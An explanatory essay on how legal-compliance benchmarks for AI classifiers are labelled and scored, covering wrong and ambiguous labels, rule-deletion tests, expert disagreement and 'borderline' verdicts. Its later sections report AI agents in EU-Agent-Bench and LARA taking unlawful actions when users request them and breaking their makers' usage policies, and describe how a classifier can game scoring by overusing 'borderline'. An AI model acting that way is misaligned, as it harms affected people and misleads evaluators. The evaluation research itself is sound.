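The two wrong labels were plain mistakes. In each decision the Commission had ordered the release of information, but the program had found words about a penalty or a dismissal in a passage on the case's history. If one label in 20 is wrong in a dataset used as a test, a classifier that makes no errors will score about 95%, and an evaluator can't tell from that score whether the classifier or the labels are wrong.

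### The labels in OmniCompliance-100K

Real cases are not always better than invented ones, because somebody still has to choose and label them. *OmniCompliance-100K* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) contains 106,009 cases under 12,985 rules from 74 laws and policies, including the AI Act, the GDPR and Reddit's user agreement. For each rule, a search agent running on xAI's Grok 4.1 (2025) looked for eight to ten real examples on the web, summarised them, and labelled each one as complying or violating. Its instructions required neutral wording that would not reveal the label, and allowed "closely analogous" examples if it found no exact match.

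Three doctoral students in computational linguistics rated how relevant the rule was in 2,220 of the cases, but they did not check whether the labels were right. Some of the examples printed in the paper look wrong, including two whose labels a lawyer would object to before any question of interpretation came up. In one, Mistral AI "violates" California's SB 53 because it published little safety information about models that it released in 2023 and 2024. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the quoted passage explains why the state needs reporting duties but does not impose any. In the other, a border surveillance project that ended in 2020 "complies" with the EU AI Act, which dates from 2024.

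Qwen2.5-3B (2024), a very small model, did better on these cases than much larger ones. Its average F1 over the two labels was 88.6%, compared with 84.9% for the larger Qwen2.5-7B (2024) and 85.6% for Grok 4.1, which had labelled the cases. Hu and colleagues take this to suggest that firms could use small models for compliance at low cost. But the cases may just be easy to sort by tone.

Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, found evidence for this second explanation. A program they trained to classify OmniCompliance cases using only word counts, without the rule or the description of the outcome, reached an AUC of about 0.93, where chance is 0.5. A measure of positive and negative tone that they had fitted to film reviews reached 0.91. On AIReg-Bench, where human experts assigned the labels, counting the words in the documents gave 0.96.

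The researchers judged four of the seven public compliance benchmarks they examined unsuitable for testing whether a classifier applies a rule. On one of the four, a word-counting program did well by reading only the rule, because some rules nearly always came with the same answer. This doesn't prove that language models take the same shortcuts, but a high score on such a benchmark can't rule it out.

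### Deleting, swapping and negating the rule

One way to find out is to change the rule and see whether the verdict changes. The same team did this in *Verdict Without the Rule* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, October 2026). They gave five models 3,946 OmniCompliance cases from 20 areas of law and company policy, then asked for each verdict again after altering the rule in up to three ways, without changing the case.

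The deletion test removed the rule altogether. The swap test replaced it with a rule from another area, so a privacy case might come with a rule on electronic money. The negation test changed "must" and "shall" to "must not" and "shall not", so it could be used only on rules that contained those words. The table shows how often each model's verdict matched the original label. All five models date from 2024.

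| Model | Original rule | Rule deleted | Rule swapped | Rule negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.9% | 91.4% | 89.4% | 89.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.9% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 83.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 90.3% | 90.7% | 83.2% | 79.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 90.3% | 91.6% | 89.6% | 88.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 50.0% | 50.1% | 50.9% |

The four general-purpose models stayed within 4 points of their original accuracy when the rule was missing, and two of them did slightly better. Deleting the rule changed between 5% and 8% of their verdicts. The models might have learned the rule in training, because their training data includes the GDPR and other public laws. A good privacy lawyer could also decide many GDPR cases without opening the text. But this knowledge doesn't help with a company policy that wasn't in the training data, and it could be harmful if the law changed and the model applied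 the old version from memory.

Negation provides stronger evidence that the models do not always follow a rule's text. If a rule says that a firm must delete certain data and the firm has deleted it, negating the rule turns compliance into a violation. A model that followed the text would change its verdict here, yet negation changed only 6% to 14% of the general-purpose models' verdicts. Some of the unchanged verdicts may have been correct because the altered "must" had no bearing on the case, but the researchers did not work out the right answer under each altered rule.

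A more serious limitation is that the standard prompt included only the first 300 characters of each rule, so some models never received the relevant text. One OmniCompliance rule on money laundering is about 600 characters long. Its first two sentences explain why authorities need time limits for exchanging information, and the duty to tell another authority about a delay comes at the end, well past the cutoff. If a model's verdict doesn't account for this duty, we can't tell whether the model would have applied it if the prompt had included it.

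In a further experiment, the researchers gave each model the full rule and told it to copy out the clause that applied before giving a verdict. On cases where changing the rule had made no difference to Llama 3.3 70B, no model improved significantly, and Qwen2.5 7B became 2.8 points less accurate.

Llama Guard 3, the fifth model, failed for a different reason. It is a guard model, a classifier that screens chatbot conversations for unsafe content, and Meta trained it on 14 fixed categories such as violent crime. The researchers gave it a legal rule in place of those categories. It answered "compliant" about 98% of the time and was right about half the time, because roughly half of the cases were compliant.

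### Cases in which the rule mattered

Sadhu and colleagues think most of the cases were easy enough to decide from the facts alone, so they do not conclude that the general-purpose models ignore rules. To support this explanation, they picked out the cases that a model got right with the rule and wrong without it. Each general-purpose model had between 94 and 187 such cases, or 2% to 5% of the total. Swapping the rule changed 73% to 78% of the verdicts on these cases, compared with 8% to 12% across the whole test.

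The contrast is partly due to how the researchers chose the cases. A model that is nearly undecided may change its answer after any edit to the prompt, and selecting cases in which deletion changed the verdict will pick out many of these. The researchers calculated how many verdicts would change if the answers before and after the swap were unrelated, given how often the model gave each answer. This rate was 67% to 72% for the general-purpose models, and only Llama 3.1 8B clearly exceeded its own calculated rate. Swapping the rule changed Llama Guard 3's verdict in all 49 of its selected cases, but the model had evidently just returned to its usual answer of "compliant".

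Negation gives even weaker support. It changed between 33% and 52% of the general-purpose models' verdicts on the selected cases to which it applied, so reversing the duty often made no difference even in cases where including the rule had changed the verdict. These figures come from only 31 to 53 cases per model. The evidence is consistent with most OmniCompliance cases being easy, but it doesn't establish that the models apply the rule correctly in the rest.

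The results depend on the test set. On ContractNLI, where a model checks a statement against an excerpt from a contract, Llama 3.3 70B was right 79% of the time, and altering the statement changed 32% of its verdicts, about four times the share on OmniCompliance. The model also changed 26% of its verdicts on two LegalBench tasks, but its accuracy there was no better than chance, so those changes are not evidence of careful reading.

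### Cases that require both the rule and the facts

In a better test, a classifier cannot find the answer from the facts alone. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* introduces 200 sets of four cases, made by combining each of two rules with each of two descriptions. In one set, a bank may make simplified checks on dormant accounts with balances below certain limits, and it has made them on an account holding $2,500.

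| | Retail account | Institutional account |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of $1,000 for retail, $5,000 for institutional | Violation | Compliant |
| Limit of $5,000 for retail, $1,000 for institutional | Compliant | Violation |

In each set of four cases, each rule and each description appears once with each answer, so counting words doesn't help predict the answer. A reader has to identify the type of account, find its limit and compare the two numbers. All of these are clear cases, and someone who guessed would get all four right one time in 16.

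Llama 3.1 8B got no complete set right when it had to answer immediately, but it got about three-quarters of a sample of 40 sets right when it could reason step by step first. Although the test was small and used a single prompt, the model and the cases were the same, so the failure came from having to answer immediately and not from a lack of ability. Simpson and colleagues saw a slight effect in the same direction. GPT-5.4 got 19 of their 20 harder insurance scenarios right when it answered immediately, and all 20 when set to reason first.

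The researchers also tested Latent Policy Guard (2026), a guard model designed to apply whatever policy the user supplies. It got 1% of the sets right. In a separate experiment, they gave it a list of rules that included the one a case violated, and it correctly identified that rule's position in the list 91% to 95% of the time. When they replaced the violated rule with its counterpart, which allowed the same conduct, the model changed its verdict in only 7% of the cases it had flagged. A lawyer checking its output would usually have seen the right rule cited, even though the verdict barely depended on the rule's content.

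## Choosing the correct answer for an ambiguous case

In the bank example, anyone can check the label by looking up the account's limit and comparing two numbers. But in the case of the recruiter who reviews 600 rankings a day, competent lawyers could defend either answer. An evaluator who includes that case in a test still has to give it a reference label, so a classifier's score depends partly on the evaluator's choice.

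### How AIReg-Bench gets its labels

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can judge compliance with the EU AI Act. Companies rarely publish the technical documentation that a real assessment relies on, so the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini (2025) invent some. The model first described fictional high-risk systems for eight uses, such as credit scoring and exam monitoring. It then planned ways a system might break each of five articles, on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security. Finally, it wrote an excerpt of documentation to fit each plan, without commenting on whether the system complied. This gave 120 excerpts, three for each combination of use and article. The researchers steered a third of them towards compliance and the rest towards violations that were "subtle and not blatant".

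The reference labels come from human scores, not from these plans. Six people with legal training, two of them qualified lawyers, scored the excerpts, with three people scoring each excerpt. A score of 1 meant a very low probability that the system complied with the article, and 5 a very high probability. The reference label is the median of the three scores.

One excerpt describes SafeRoute, a fictional system that predicts road hazards. Its makers trained it mostly on data from wealthy city centres. Outlying districts had about 35% of the roads but supplied less than 12% of the incident reports, and the system underestimated the risk there. The makers only partly corrected this and added a warning to the documentation. The excerpt was meant to show a violation of Article 10, which covers data quality, but the annotators gave it scores of 2, 3 and 3. The annotator who gave the 2 explained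 that the article has few bright-line requirements, so it was hard to say where compliance ends.

The label is therefore 3, a "moderate probability" of compliance. One of the annotators who gave a 3 also wrote that the system "does not fully comply", so the label may not mean an even chance of compliance. The scale has no separate way to record that an annotator is unsure, that lawyers would disagree, or that a system meets some requirements and fails others.

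Krippendorff's alpha for the annotators was 0.651, which Marino and colleagues consider too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from two people, one who tended to score low (a bias of −0.917 points) and one who tended to score high (+0.600). Without them, alpha would have been 0.786. The researchers were right to keep both annotators' scores. A strict annotator may be reading the law correctly, and removing people because they disagree raises alpha whether or not the remaining scores are correct.

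The annotators disagreed most about risk management in a credit-scoring system, which they scored 1, 5 and 5. Its label is 5, the same as if all three had scored it 5. A model that scored it 1 would be off by four points, the largest possible error.

### What agreement with the median can hide

Marino and colleagues gave ten models from 2024 and 2025 the same task. The table shows four of them.

| Model | Weighted kappa | Same score as the median | Higher score | Lower score |
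|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 0.863 | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 0.849 | 57.5% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0.775 | 52.5% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| o3 mini (2025) | 0.624 | 44.2% | 54.2% | 1.7% |

This version of kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a one-point difference counts a sixteenth as much as a four-point one. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the median on 72 of the 120 excerpts and was off by one point on 41. Its average error implies that it was off by exactly two points on the other seven.

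This is a good result, though less good than "within one point" suggests. A program that gave every excerpt a 4 would be within one point of any median of 3, 4 or 5, and 61% of the annotators' individual scores were in that range. One point can also reverse the verdict, because the researchers convert scores of 4 and 5 to compliant and lower scores to non-compliant. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 on these verdicts was 0.911, which means about nine wrong verdicts in 120 if the medians were compliant about as often as the individual scores.

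It would help to know whether those errors occurred on excerpts the annotators agreed about. A model that gave the credit-scoring system a 4 would be one point from the median but three points from the dissenting annotator's score. Marino and colleagues do not break down the models' scores by how much the annotators disagreed, but they have published the dataset, so others could.

A test on 60 excerpts offers a partial check on correctness. It removes one annotator at a time and measures whether the model or that annotator was closer to the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro did at least as well as the human about 91% of the time and qualified as a substitute for all three annotators. GPT-5 and Grok 4 (2025) qualified for two of the three, and the other seven models qualified for none. But this test favours a model that stays near the middle of the panel. If the strict annotator was right about the credit-scoring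 system, a model would have scored worse for agreeing with that annotator.

The models also differed in strictness. o3 mini scored above the annotators' median on 54.2% of excerpts and below it on 1.7%, so a firm that relied on it would miss violations. GPT-4o was lenient too, but it ranked the excerpts from least to most compliant about as well as GPT-5 did. Its main fault was scoring everything too high. Prompting it to score harshly cut its average overestimate from 0.46 points to 0.13, but its kappa fell to 0.722. If the annotators had been more lenient, o3 mini would have looked better and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tended to score low, would have looked worse.

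The word-counting program described earlier also did well on AIReg-Bench, so some of the models' agreement with the experts may come from the wording of the excerpts. The wording can't explain all of the agreement, because GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.775 to 0.654 when the researchers withheld the text of the article.

### When some labels are wrong

Suppose that every case does have a correct answer, but that some of the labels are wrong. Let a be the classifier's true accuracy and e the share of wrong labels, and suppose that the classifier's errors are unrelated to the labels' errors. In a yes-or-no test, the classifier matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so:

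measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If a classifier is right 95% of the time and 20% of the labels are wrong, it will score 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 77%.

| True accuracy | 5% of labels wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 90% | 80% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 86% | 77% |
| 85% | 81.5% | 78% | 71% |

Wrong labels also shrink the measured differences between classifiers. The classifiers in the bottom two rows differ by 10 points in true accuracy, but by only 6 points in measured accuracy when a fifth of the labels are wrong. An evaluator would need a much larger test set to be confident of the difference.

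Anyone who knows e can reverse the formula to get the true accuracy, which is (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e). In the example, this gives (0.77 − 0.2) / 0.6, or 95%. But e is hard to estimate, because doing so requires a better set of labels.

The formula fails if the classifier and the annotators make the same mistakes. Suppose again that 20% of the labels are wrong, and that the classifier is right on 95% of the correctly labelled cases but repeats the annotators' mistake on 80% of the others. It matches 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92% of the labels, although its true accuracy is only 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 20% = 80%. This could easily happen if annotators and models learned the law from the same commentaries, and it is even more likely if another language model wrote the labels. A classifier's score on disputed labels may therefore understate or overstate its true accuracy.

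### The most a classifier can score against a panel

Suppose an ambiguous case's only label is the majority vote of three experts, each of whom independently says "violation" with probability 0.6. A classifier does best by always answering "violation". The majority agrees with it if all three experts say "violation" (0.6³ = 0.216) or exactly two do (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432). So even the best answer matches the majority only 64.8% of the time.

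AIReg-Bench's yes-or-no labels are majority votes of this kind. Each label depends on whether the median of three annotators' scores is 4 or more, which happens only if at least two of them gave a 4 or a 5.

If 80% of a test's cases were clear and correctly labelled, and the other 20% divided the panel as much as this one, a classifier that made no mistakes would average 0.8 + 0.2 × 64.8%, or about 93%. One that scored 98% on a large test like this would probably have learned the panel's habits, perhaps from training examples labelled by the same people.

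A larger panel raises the limit on accuracy. The best fixed answer would match the majority 68.3% of the time with five experts and about 98% with 101. The label becomes more stable, but the case is just as ambiguous, because 40% of lawyers would still reject the label.

### Dworkin and Hart on right answers

The error formula assumes that each case has a correct answer, which its label may not match. The panel calculation requires only experts' votes. Legal philosophers have long disagreed about whether ambiguous cases have correct answers.

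Hart thought that cases in a rule's penumbra have no right answer, so judges have discretion to choose. Ronald Dworkin, the American philosopher who succeeded Hart as professor of jurisprudence at Oxford, disagreed. He argued that law includes principles as well as rules, such as the principle that people should not profit from their own wrongs, and that judges must weigh these principles when the rules give no clear answer. In *Hard Cases* (1975), Dworkin imagined a superhumanly able judge, Hercules, who could find the decision that best fits and justifies the law as a whole. In Dworkin's view, nearly every case has a right answer, even if ordinary lawyers can't prove what it is.

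*Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* gives the example of a lawyer who files an appeal on day 16, after a stay in hospital, when the statute allows 15 days and makes no exceptions. One judge would dismiss the appeal because of the statute's wording, while another would accept it because of the purpose of the deadline and the principle of access to justice. In Dworkin's view, that principle may itself be part of the law, so an annotator who reads only the deadline could choose the wrong label. In Hart's view, if the law left the question open, no label was correct until a court decided.

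An evaluator who agrees with Dworkin should keep looking for the right label. Two experts who give opposite answers can't both be right, so it makes sense to have them exchange reasons and bring in a more senior colleague. If doubt remains, the label may be wrong, and the error formula applies. But it may be impossible to prove which answer is right, so e stays unknown and the formula can't recover the classifier's true accuracy.

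An evaluator who agrees with Hart should treat the label as a decision that a senior colleague can make, rather than an answer the colleague can discover. Another equally good colleague might decide differently, so matching the label shows only that the classifier can predict this panel's decisions. The evaluator could leave the case out, record how the experts voted, or accept more than one answer.

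*Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) accepts more than one correct label for 46 of its 239 items. The models it tested chose from 16 labels for how a later court had treated an earlier decision, for example by overruling, criticising or distinguishing it. GPT-5-mini (2025) did best, with 67.7%. However, the dataset excludes items on which reasonable experts might disagree about the treatment, so this score is little evidence of how well models handle ambiguous cases. The method also doesn't suit a yes-or-no compliance test, where accepting both answers would mark every classifier correct.

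### One disputed omission in the Thai bar exam

Whichever philosopher is right, the evaluator still needs a procedure for producing labels, and the labels can depend on the procedure. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a mock Thai bar exam. Three trained examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 essay answers. All the graders had the question, a reference answer and the official grading rules.

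Under the rules, the score depends on whether the final answer is correct and how good the reasoning is. A correct answer with unusable reasoning gets 0 or 1 out of 10, and a correct answer with good reasoning gets 7 or 8. In three of the essays, the candidate reached the correct conclusion about a company director's authority but did not cite the section that decides the point. The rules give no guidance on how serious that omission is.

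| | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Essay 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Essay 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

The examiners differed less on the other 12 essays. Their alpha was 0.36 on all 15 essays but 0.73 without these three. For the three models in the table, all from 2026, alpha was 0.77 on all 15 essays and 0.79 without these three.

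Of the 26 models, 22 gave the three essays an average score of at least 5, which the researchers count as in or near the majority's range. Three fell between the majority and examiner A, and only GPT-5.4 Nano, with an average of 2.3, came close to examiner A. Some models followed the majority only loosely. On the first essay, the three models in the table called the reasoning "acceptable", while examiner A had called it unusable and the other two examiners had called it good.

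Most of the 26 models look accurate if the label is the median of the three examiners' marks, but all of them would look too generous if examiner A alone had supplied the labels. This could realistically have happened, because one examiner graded all 50 answers to each question in the mock exam. Examiner B graded this question. Under examiner A, the three candidates would have received 4 to 6 marks fewer, in an exam with a pass mark of 15 out of 30.

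The study is too small to show how common examiner A's view is. One examiner in three held it, on three essays with the same omission, and among all Thai examiners it could be rare or even the majority view. The result is still a reason not to treat agreement between models as evidence that a label is right. An evaluator who combined the answers of these 26 models would get a nearly unanimous result on a question that divided the examiners. Choosing the model that agrees best with a human panel as a grader has a similar effect, because it favours models whose answers match the panel's majority view.

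A single senior expert can have just as much influence, as in the French study, where the third expert answered "no" to nearly every disputed pair. The Czech study *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* limited this influence by having its arbiter choose between the labels the original annotators proposed, so at least two people supported every final label. The rule prevents eccentric labels, but it would also stop an arbiter from correcting a mistake that both annotators had made.

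### Reviewing a classifier's errors

Another approach is to keep the labels and have experts review the cases that the classifier got "wrong". The Czech team's experts did this and judged about half of the errors on two types of argument reasonable. For one type, argument from practical consequences, the models often applied the label when a court discussed consequences only because a legal rule required it to. The annotation guidelines excluded such passages, but a lawyer could easily see why a model would include them.

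The team had refined the guidelines on more than 200 decisions, adding definitions, examples and flowcharts, but agreement on this type of argument stayed at an alpha of about 0.2. The researchers concluded that the concept itself was unclear. Better instructions can't resolve that, because legal theory has left the question open.

An evaluator learns much more from reviewing errors than from counting them, but reviewing only the errors does not produce a fair accuracy figure, because it can raise the score but never lower it. Suppose a classifier matches the label on 80 of 100 cases, and reviewers accept half of its 20 errors, so that it now seems to be 90% accurate. The reviewers never looked at the 80 matches and might have rejected some of those labels. Comparing two classifiers also requires reviewing both sets of errors, preferably without telling the reviewers which answer came from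 the label and which from the classifier.

### Legal citations and a lawyer's corrections

Researchers who test AI agents often try to avoid disputed labels by tying each answer to a specific legal provision. In *EU-Agent-Bench*, Lichkovski, Müller and colleagues (2025) wrote 60 ordinary work requests that an agent could carry out lawfully or unlawfully, then reworded them to make 600. The requests cover six areas, including data protection, copyright and consumer protection. A program compares the agent's actions with a list of unlawful choices, each supported by a citation to EU law.

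Of the seven models tested, all from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash acted lawfully most often, in 55.3% of runs, and Qwen3 14B least often, in 38.1%. These figures don't measure whether an agent can recognise a violation, because it might label an action as unlawful if asked and still carry it out when a user requests it.

The citations make the scoring consistent, because no grader has to interpret the agent's behaviour. But a citation only identifies the provision used to choose the answer. Somebody still had to decide that the provision covers the action and that no exception applies. The method works best when the options are few and distinct, and Lichkovski and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly had to limit the agents to fixed choices. They also discarded runs in which the agent did not use the necessary tool, which left only about 30% of runs in the worst category, so the results may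 not represent how the agents would usually behave.

LARA, a test published in May 2026 by the Aithos Foundation, relies more on human judgment. It places an agent in a simulated business and gives it instructions that it can't follow without breaking a specific provision of the AI Act or the GDPR. A panel of language models labels each record according to whether the agent broke the law. A compliance lawyer then checked the labels, and the team corrected the errors. A follow-up, *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* (2026), reports that average compliance rose from 31% to 44% when the agents received the text of the law and examples of what to avoid.

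In the follow-up, the team also checked whether the agents had broken their own makers' usage policies. It could not correct these verdicts, because the policies use hedged language and there was no verified answer to check against. The reported violation rates, from 2% for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) to 79% for Grok 4.3 (2026), are therefore based on the models' uncorrected verdicts. These rates are less trustworthy than the legal figures, even though both come from the same kind of test. The legal figures have a weakness too, because a lawyer who sees a proposed verdict first may be inclined to accept it when the law is unclear. Having the lawyer decide some cases without seeing the verdict would show how often this happens.

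### Labels that expire

Even a well-chosen label can become wrong when new guidance comes out. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, could change many labels on whether a system is high-risk. The draft was due by 2 February (Bollard, King and colleagues, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, 2026), so firms had to classify their systems without it for months.

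Suppose that in 2025 an evaluator asked three lawyers whether software that organises the information in job applicants' CVs is high-risk. Annex III covers software that analyses job applications, but Article 6(3) makes an exception for some narrow or preparatory tasks. Two of the lawyers said yes, so the evaluator labelled the case "high-risk". Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act High-Risk Systems* (2026) explains that the draft lists this kind of software as an example of the exception, provided that it does not profile people. The case is now less ambiguous, and the label is probably wrong.

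The draft also helps clarify "safety component", one of the terms that confused the employees in the questionnaire study. AI that controls a lift's doors counts as a safety component even if its maker only wanted the lift to run efficiently, because a fault could injure someone. Software that recommends music in a connected toy does not count.

Outdated labels lower the scores of classifiers that follow current law. If new guidance reverses the answer in 10 of 100 test cases, a classifier that follows the guidance perfectly will score 90% against the old labels. One that was never given the guidance and repeats the old answers will score 100%, so a buyer who relied on the test would choose it.

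Until the Commission adopts the final version, it is safer to treat cases whose labels would change under the draft as ambiguous and to note the draft's interpretation. The Commission may still revise the draft, so an evaluator who relabels cases because of it may have to relabel them again. EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter, reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. Even then, the Court of Justice will have final authority over interpretation, as with the transparency guidelines.

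Court decisions raise the same problem in countries where judges follow precedent. Lawyers there use commercial services whose editors track whether later courts have overruled or criticised a decision. Demir and Canbaz cite earlier research that found many mistakes in these services. Lawyers know to check, but someone who downloads an old test set may not realise that its labels need checking too.

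The May draft does not change AIReg-Bench's labels, because every system in that test is meant to be high-risk and the annotators judged only whether it met its duties. Marino and colleagues describe their labels as a snapshot from September 2025, before any court had interpreted the Act and before its technical standards were ready. A system that meets those standards will be presumed to comply with the Act. The Commission also plans separate guidance on the duties themselves. If the standards or the guidance explain how far a provider must go to correct a known gap in its data, the SafeRoute excerpt may have a clear answer, which would make its label of 3 out of date.

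## Scoring uncertainty and referral to a human

Even an up-to-date label records only one answer. If seven experts split five to two on a case, a classifier gets full credit for giving the majority's answer and none for giving the minority's. An evaluator can instead compare the classifier's probabilities with the experts' votes, accept any answer that a competent lawyer could defend, or let the classifier answer "borderline". All of these methods score ambiguous cases more fairly, but each creates new ways to get a good score without good judgment.

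### Comparing probabilities with votes

Many classifiers give a probability with each answer. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, proposed measuring how far these probabilities are from the shares of people who chose each answer:

distance = ½ × (|difference on "violation"| + |difference on "compliant"|)

Suppose five of seven experts say "violation" (71.4%) and two say "compliant" (28.6%). A classifier that gives "violation" 90% and "compliant" 10% is too high on the first and too low on the second by 18.6 points each, so its distance from the experts, calculated as half the sum of the two differences, is 18.6 points. A classifier that gives 70% and 30% is 1.4 points away. Scoring against the majority label would count both classifiers as correct.

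A classifier scores better on the distance if its probabilities reflect disagreement among experts, but it scores worse on an ordinary calibration test. If a classifier gave "violation" a probability of 71% on many cases like this one, it would match the majority label every time, and the test would show it as underconfident by 29 points. Baan and colleagues showed this effect on a language task for which 100 people had judged each item. A program that reproduced the vote shares exactly had a calibration error of 0.25, while RoBERTa (2019), an early language model whose probabilities were 26 points from the vote shares on average, had a lower error of 0.14.

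A classifier can get closer to the vote share on disputed cases by moving every probability towards 50%, as temperature scaling did in the split-vote study by Xu and colleagues. On the 5 to 2 vote, a program that answers 50% to everything is 21.4 points away, while a classifier that reads the case and gives "violation" 95% is 23.6 points away. A test that includes unanimous cases will detect this, because the program is always 50 points away on them.

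Baan and colleagues describe their distance as a proper scoring rule, meaning that a classifier scores best by reporting its actual probability estimates. This is true if the vote shares are exact, but it can fail when they come from a few experts. Suppose 90% of all lawyers would call a case a violation, and the evaluator asks three of them. All three will say "violation" 73% of the time. A classifier that reports 90% will be 14.6 points from the panel's vote share on average, while one that reports 100% will be only 10 points away. Squaring the differences, as the Brier score does, removes this reward for overstating confidence.

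A small panel's votes are an imprecise measure of what the whole profession thinks, and squaring the distance doesn't change that. If five-sevenths of the profession would say "violation", a classifier that gave that probability would still be about 13 percentage points from the votes of a random panel of seven, on average. With 100 experts, it would be about 4 points away. Few legal test sets will ever have 100 lawyers per case, so the distance is more useful when averaged over many cases than when used to judge a single one.

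A classifier trained on a panel's votes may also learn that panel's habits. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) checked for this by training models on the votes of 80 annotators and scoring them against the votes of 20 others. Its conclusions held under this test, but a legal evaluator with three annotators can't easily reserve some of them for scoring.

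### Accepting any defensible answer

A vote also doesn't show what the experts thought of the answer they didn't choose. In one case, five experts might think only "violation" is defensible, while the other two think only "compliant" is. In another, all seven might think both answers are defensible, with five leaning towards "violation". Both votes are 5 to 2, but whichever answer the classifier gives, some experts would call it wrong in the first case and none would in the second.

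Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, recommend asking raters to select every answer they find reasonable (a "response set") instead of forcing them to choose one. The method can change which model an evaluator picks. In a test of five commercial language models rating the toxicity of online comments, the model that did best under the usual forced-choice validation performed 34% worse than the one chosen using response sets.

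If an evaluator accepts either answer on ambiguous cases, a classifier in a yes-or-no compliance test can't get any of them wrong, and random guessing would score just as well on them. Suppose a classifier gets 760 of 800 clear cases right and matches a single reference label on 120 of 200 ambiguous ones. Its overall accuracy is 88%, but it rises to 96% if the evaluator accepts either answer on the ambiguous cases.

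The scoring also gives the classifier's maker a reason to argue that the cases the classifier got wrong are ambiguous. If the maker persuades the evaluator to reclassify 20 of the 40 errors on clear cases as ambiguous, overall accuracy rises to 98% and clear-case accuracy rises from 95% to 97.4%. Some of those arguments may be correct, but reviewing errors alone can only raise the score, so the evaluator should finish sorting the cases into clear and ambiguous before seeing the classifier's answers.

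### A "borderline" verdict

Guerdan and colleagues point out that a "maybe" option lets a rater report that both answers are reasonable. A classifier can have the same option. In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) built a program in which one language model argues that a text breaks a rule, another defends the text, and a third judges the debate. In the legal version, the judge can answer "compliant", "violation" or "borderline", which its prompt defines as an "ambiguous case requiring nuanced legal interpretation".

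The researchers tested this version on chatbot replies that might break EU data protection or copyright law. A legal expert reviewed 33 of the program's verdicts, along with its reasoning, and agreed with 31 (93.9%). The expert saw the program's answer first, which makes agreement more likely, and the overall agreement rate doesn't measure whether the program used "borderline" on the right cases.

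CourtGuard's general safety version uses "borderline" in a different sense. Its judge rates a text from 1 to 3 for how seriously it breaks policy and from 1 to 3 for how much practical harm it could do, then labels the text "borderline" if the two ratings add up to 4. A text that plainly breaks the policy (3) but could do little harm (1) is therefore "borderline". Anyone scoring such verdicts needs to check whether the label means that the law is unclear or that the offence is moderate.

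A model may not use the verdict even when the prompt offers it. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested this in fact-checking, where the correct label is "conflicting" if some evidence supports a claim and some contradicts it. The prompt described this label in detail, told the models not to pick a side when it applied and gave three worked examples. On 150 claims labelled "conflicting", GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Small 4 (all 2026) and gpt-oss-120b (2025) still picked a side 21% to 48% of the time. When the prompt only named the possible labels, they did so 59% to 64% of the time.

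Two of the models could often identify the conflict when asked about it directly. Xu went back to the claims on which they had wrongly given a one-sided verdict and asked in a new conversation whether the evidence was mixed. They answered yes in about two-thirds of these cases. Three of the four models gave one-sided verdicts less often when they had to break each claim into parts first, but some of that gain came from labeling one-sided evidence "conflicting". Nobody has independently confirmed the dataset's "conflicting" labels, and legal ambiguity isn't the same as mixed evidence, so the exact rates may not apply to compliance work.

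Allowing a "borderline" verdict rewards a classifier for recognising an ambiguous case, provided that the verdict counts as wrong on clear ones. If "borderline" instead earns 0.8 points on any case, compared with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a classifier gains by answering "borderline" whenever its chance of being right is below 80%. This holds even if the law is clear and the classifier has merely failed to track the exceptions. Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases, since a program that always answers "borderline" is 80% accurate on a test in which 80% of cases are ambiguous.

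### Coverage and error among decided cases

*READY or Not* (2026), which evaluates AI agents together with the people who review their work, distinguishes a "borderline" verdict (an answer about the law) from abstention (a decision about who should handle the case). A correct "indeterminate" verdict may need no further work, while a firm may still want a human to check a confident "compliant" verdict if a lot of money depends on it.

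For a classifier that can abstain, coverage is the share of all cases that it decides itself, and the error among decided cases is the share of those decisions that are wrong. If a classifier decides 900 of 1,000 cases and gets 18 wrong, its coverage is 90% and its error among decided cases is 2%. Lowering coverage should reduce this error, because the classifier can refer the cases it is least certain about to a human.

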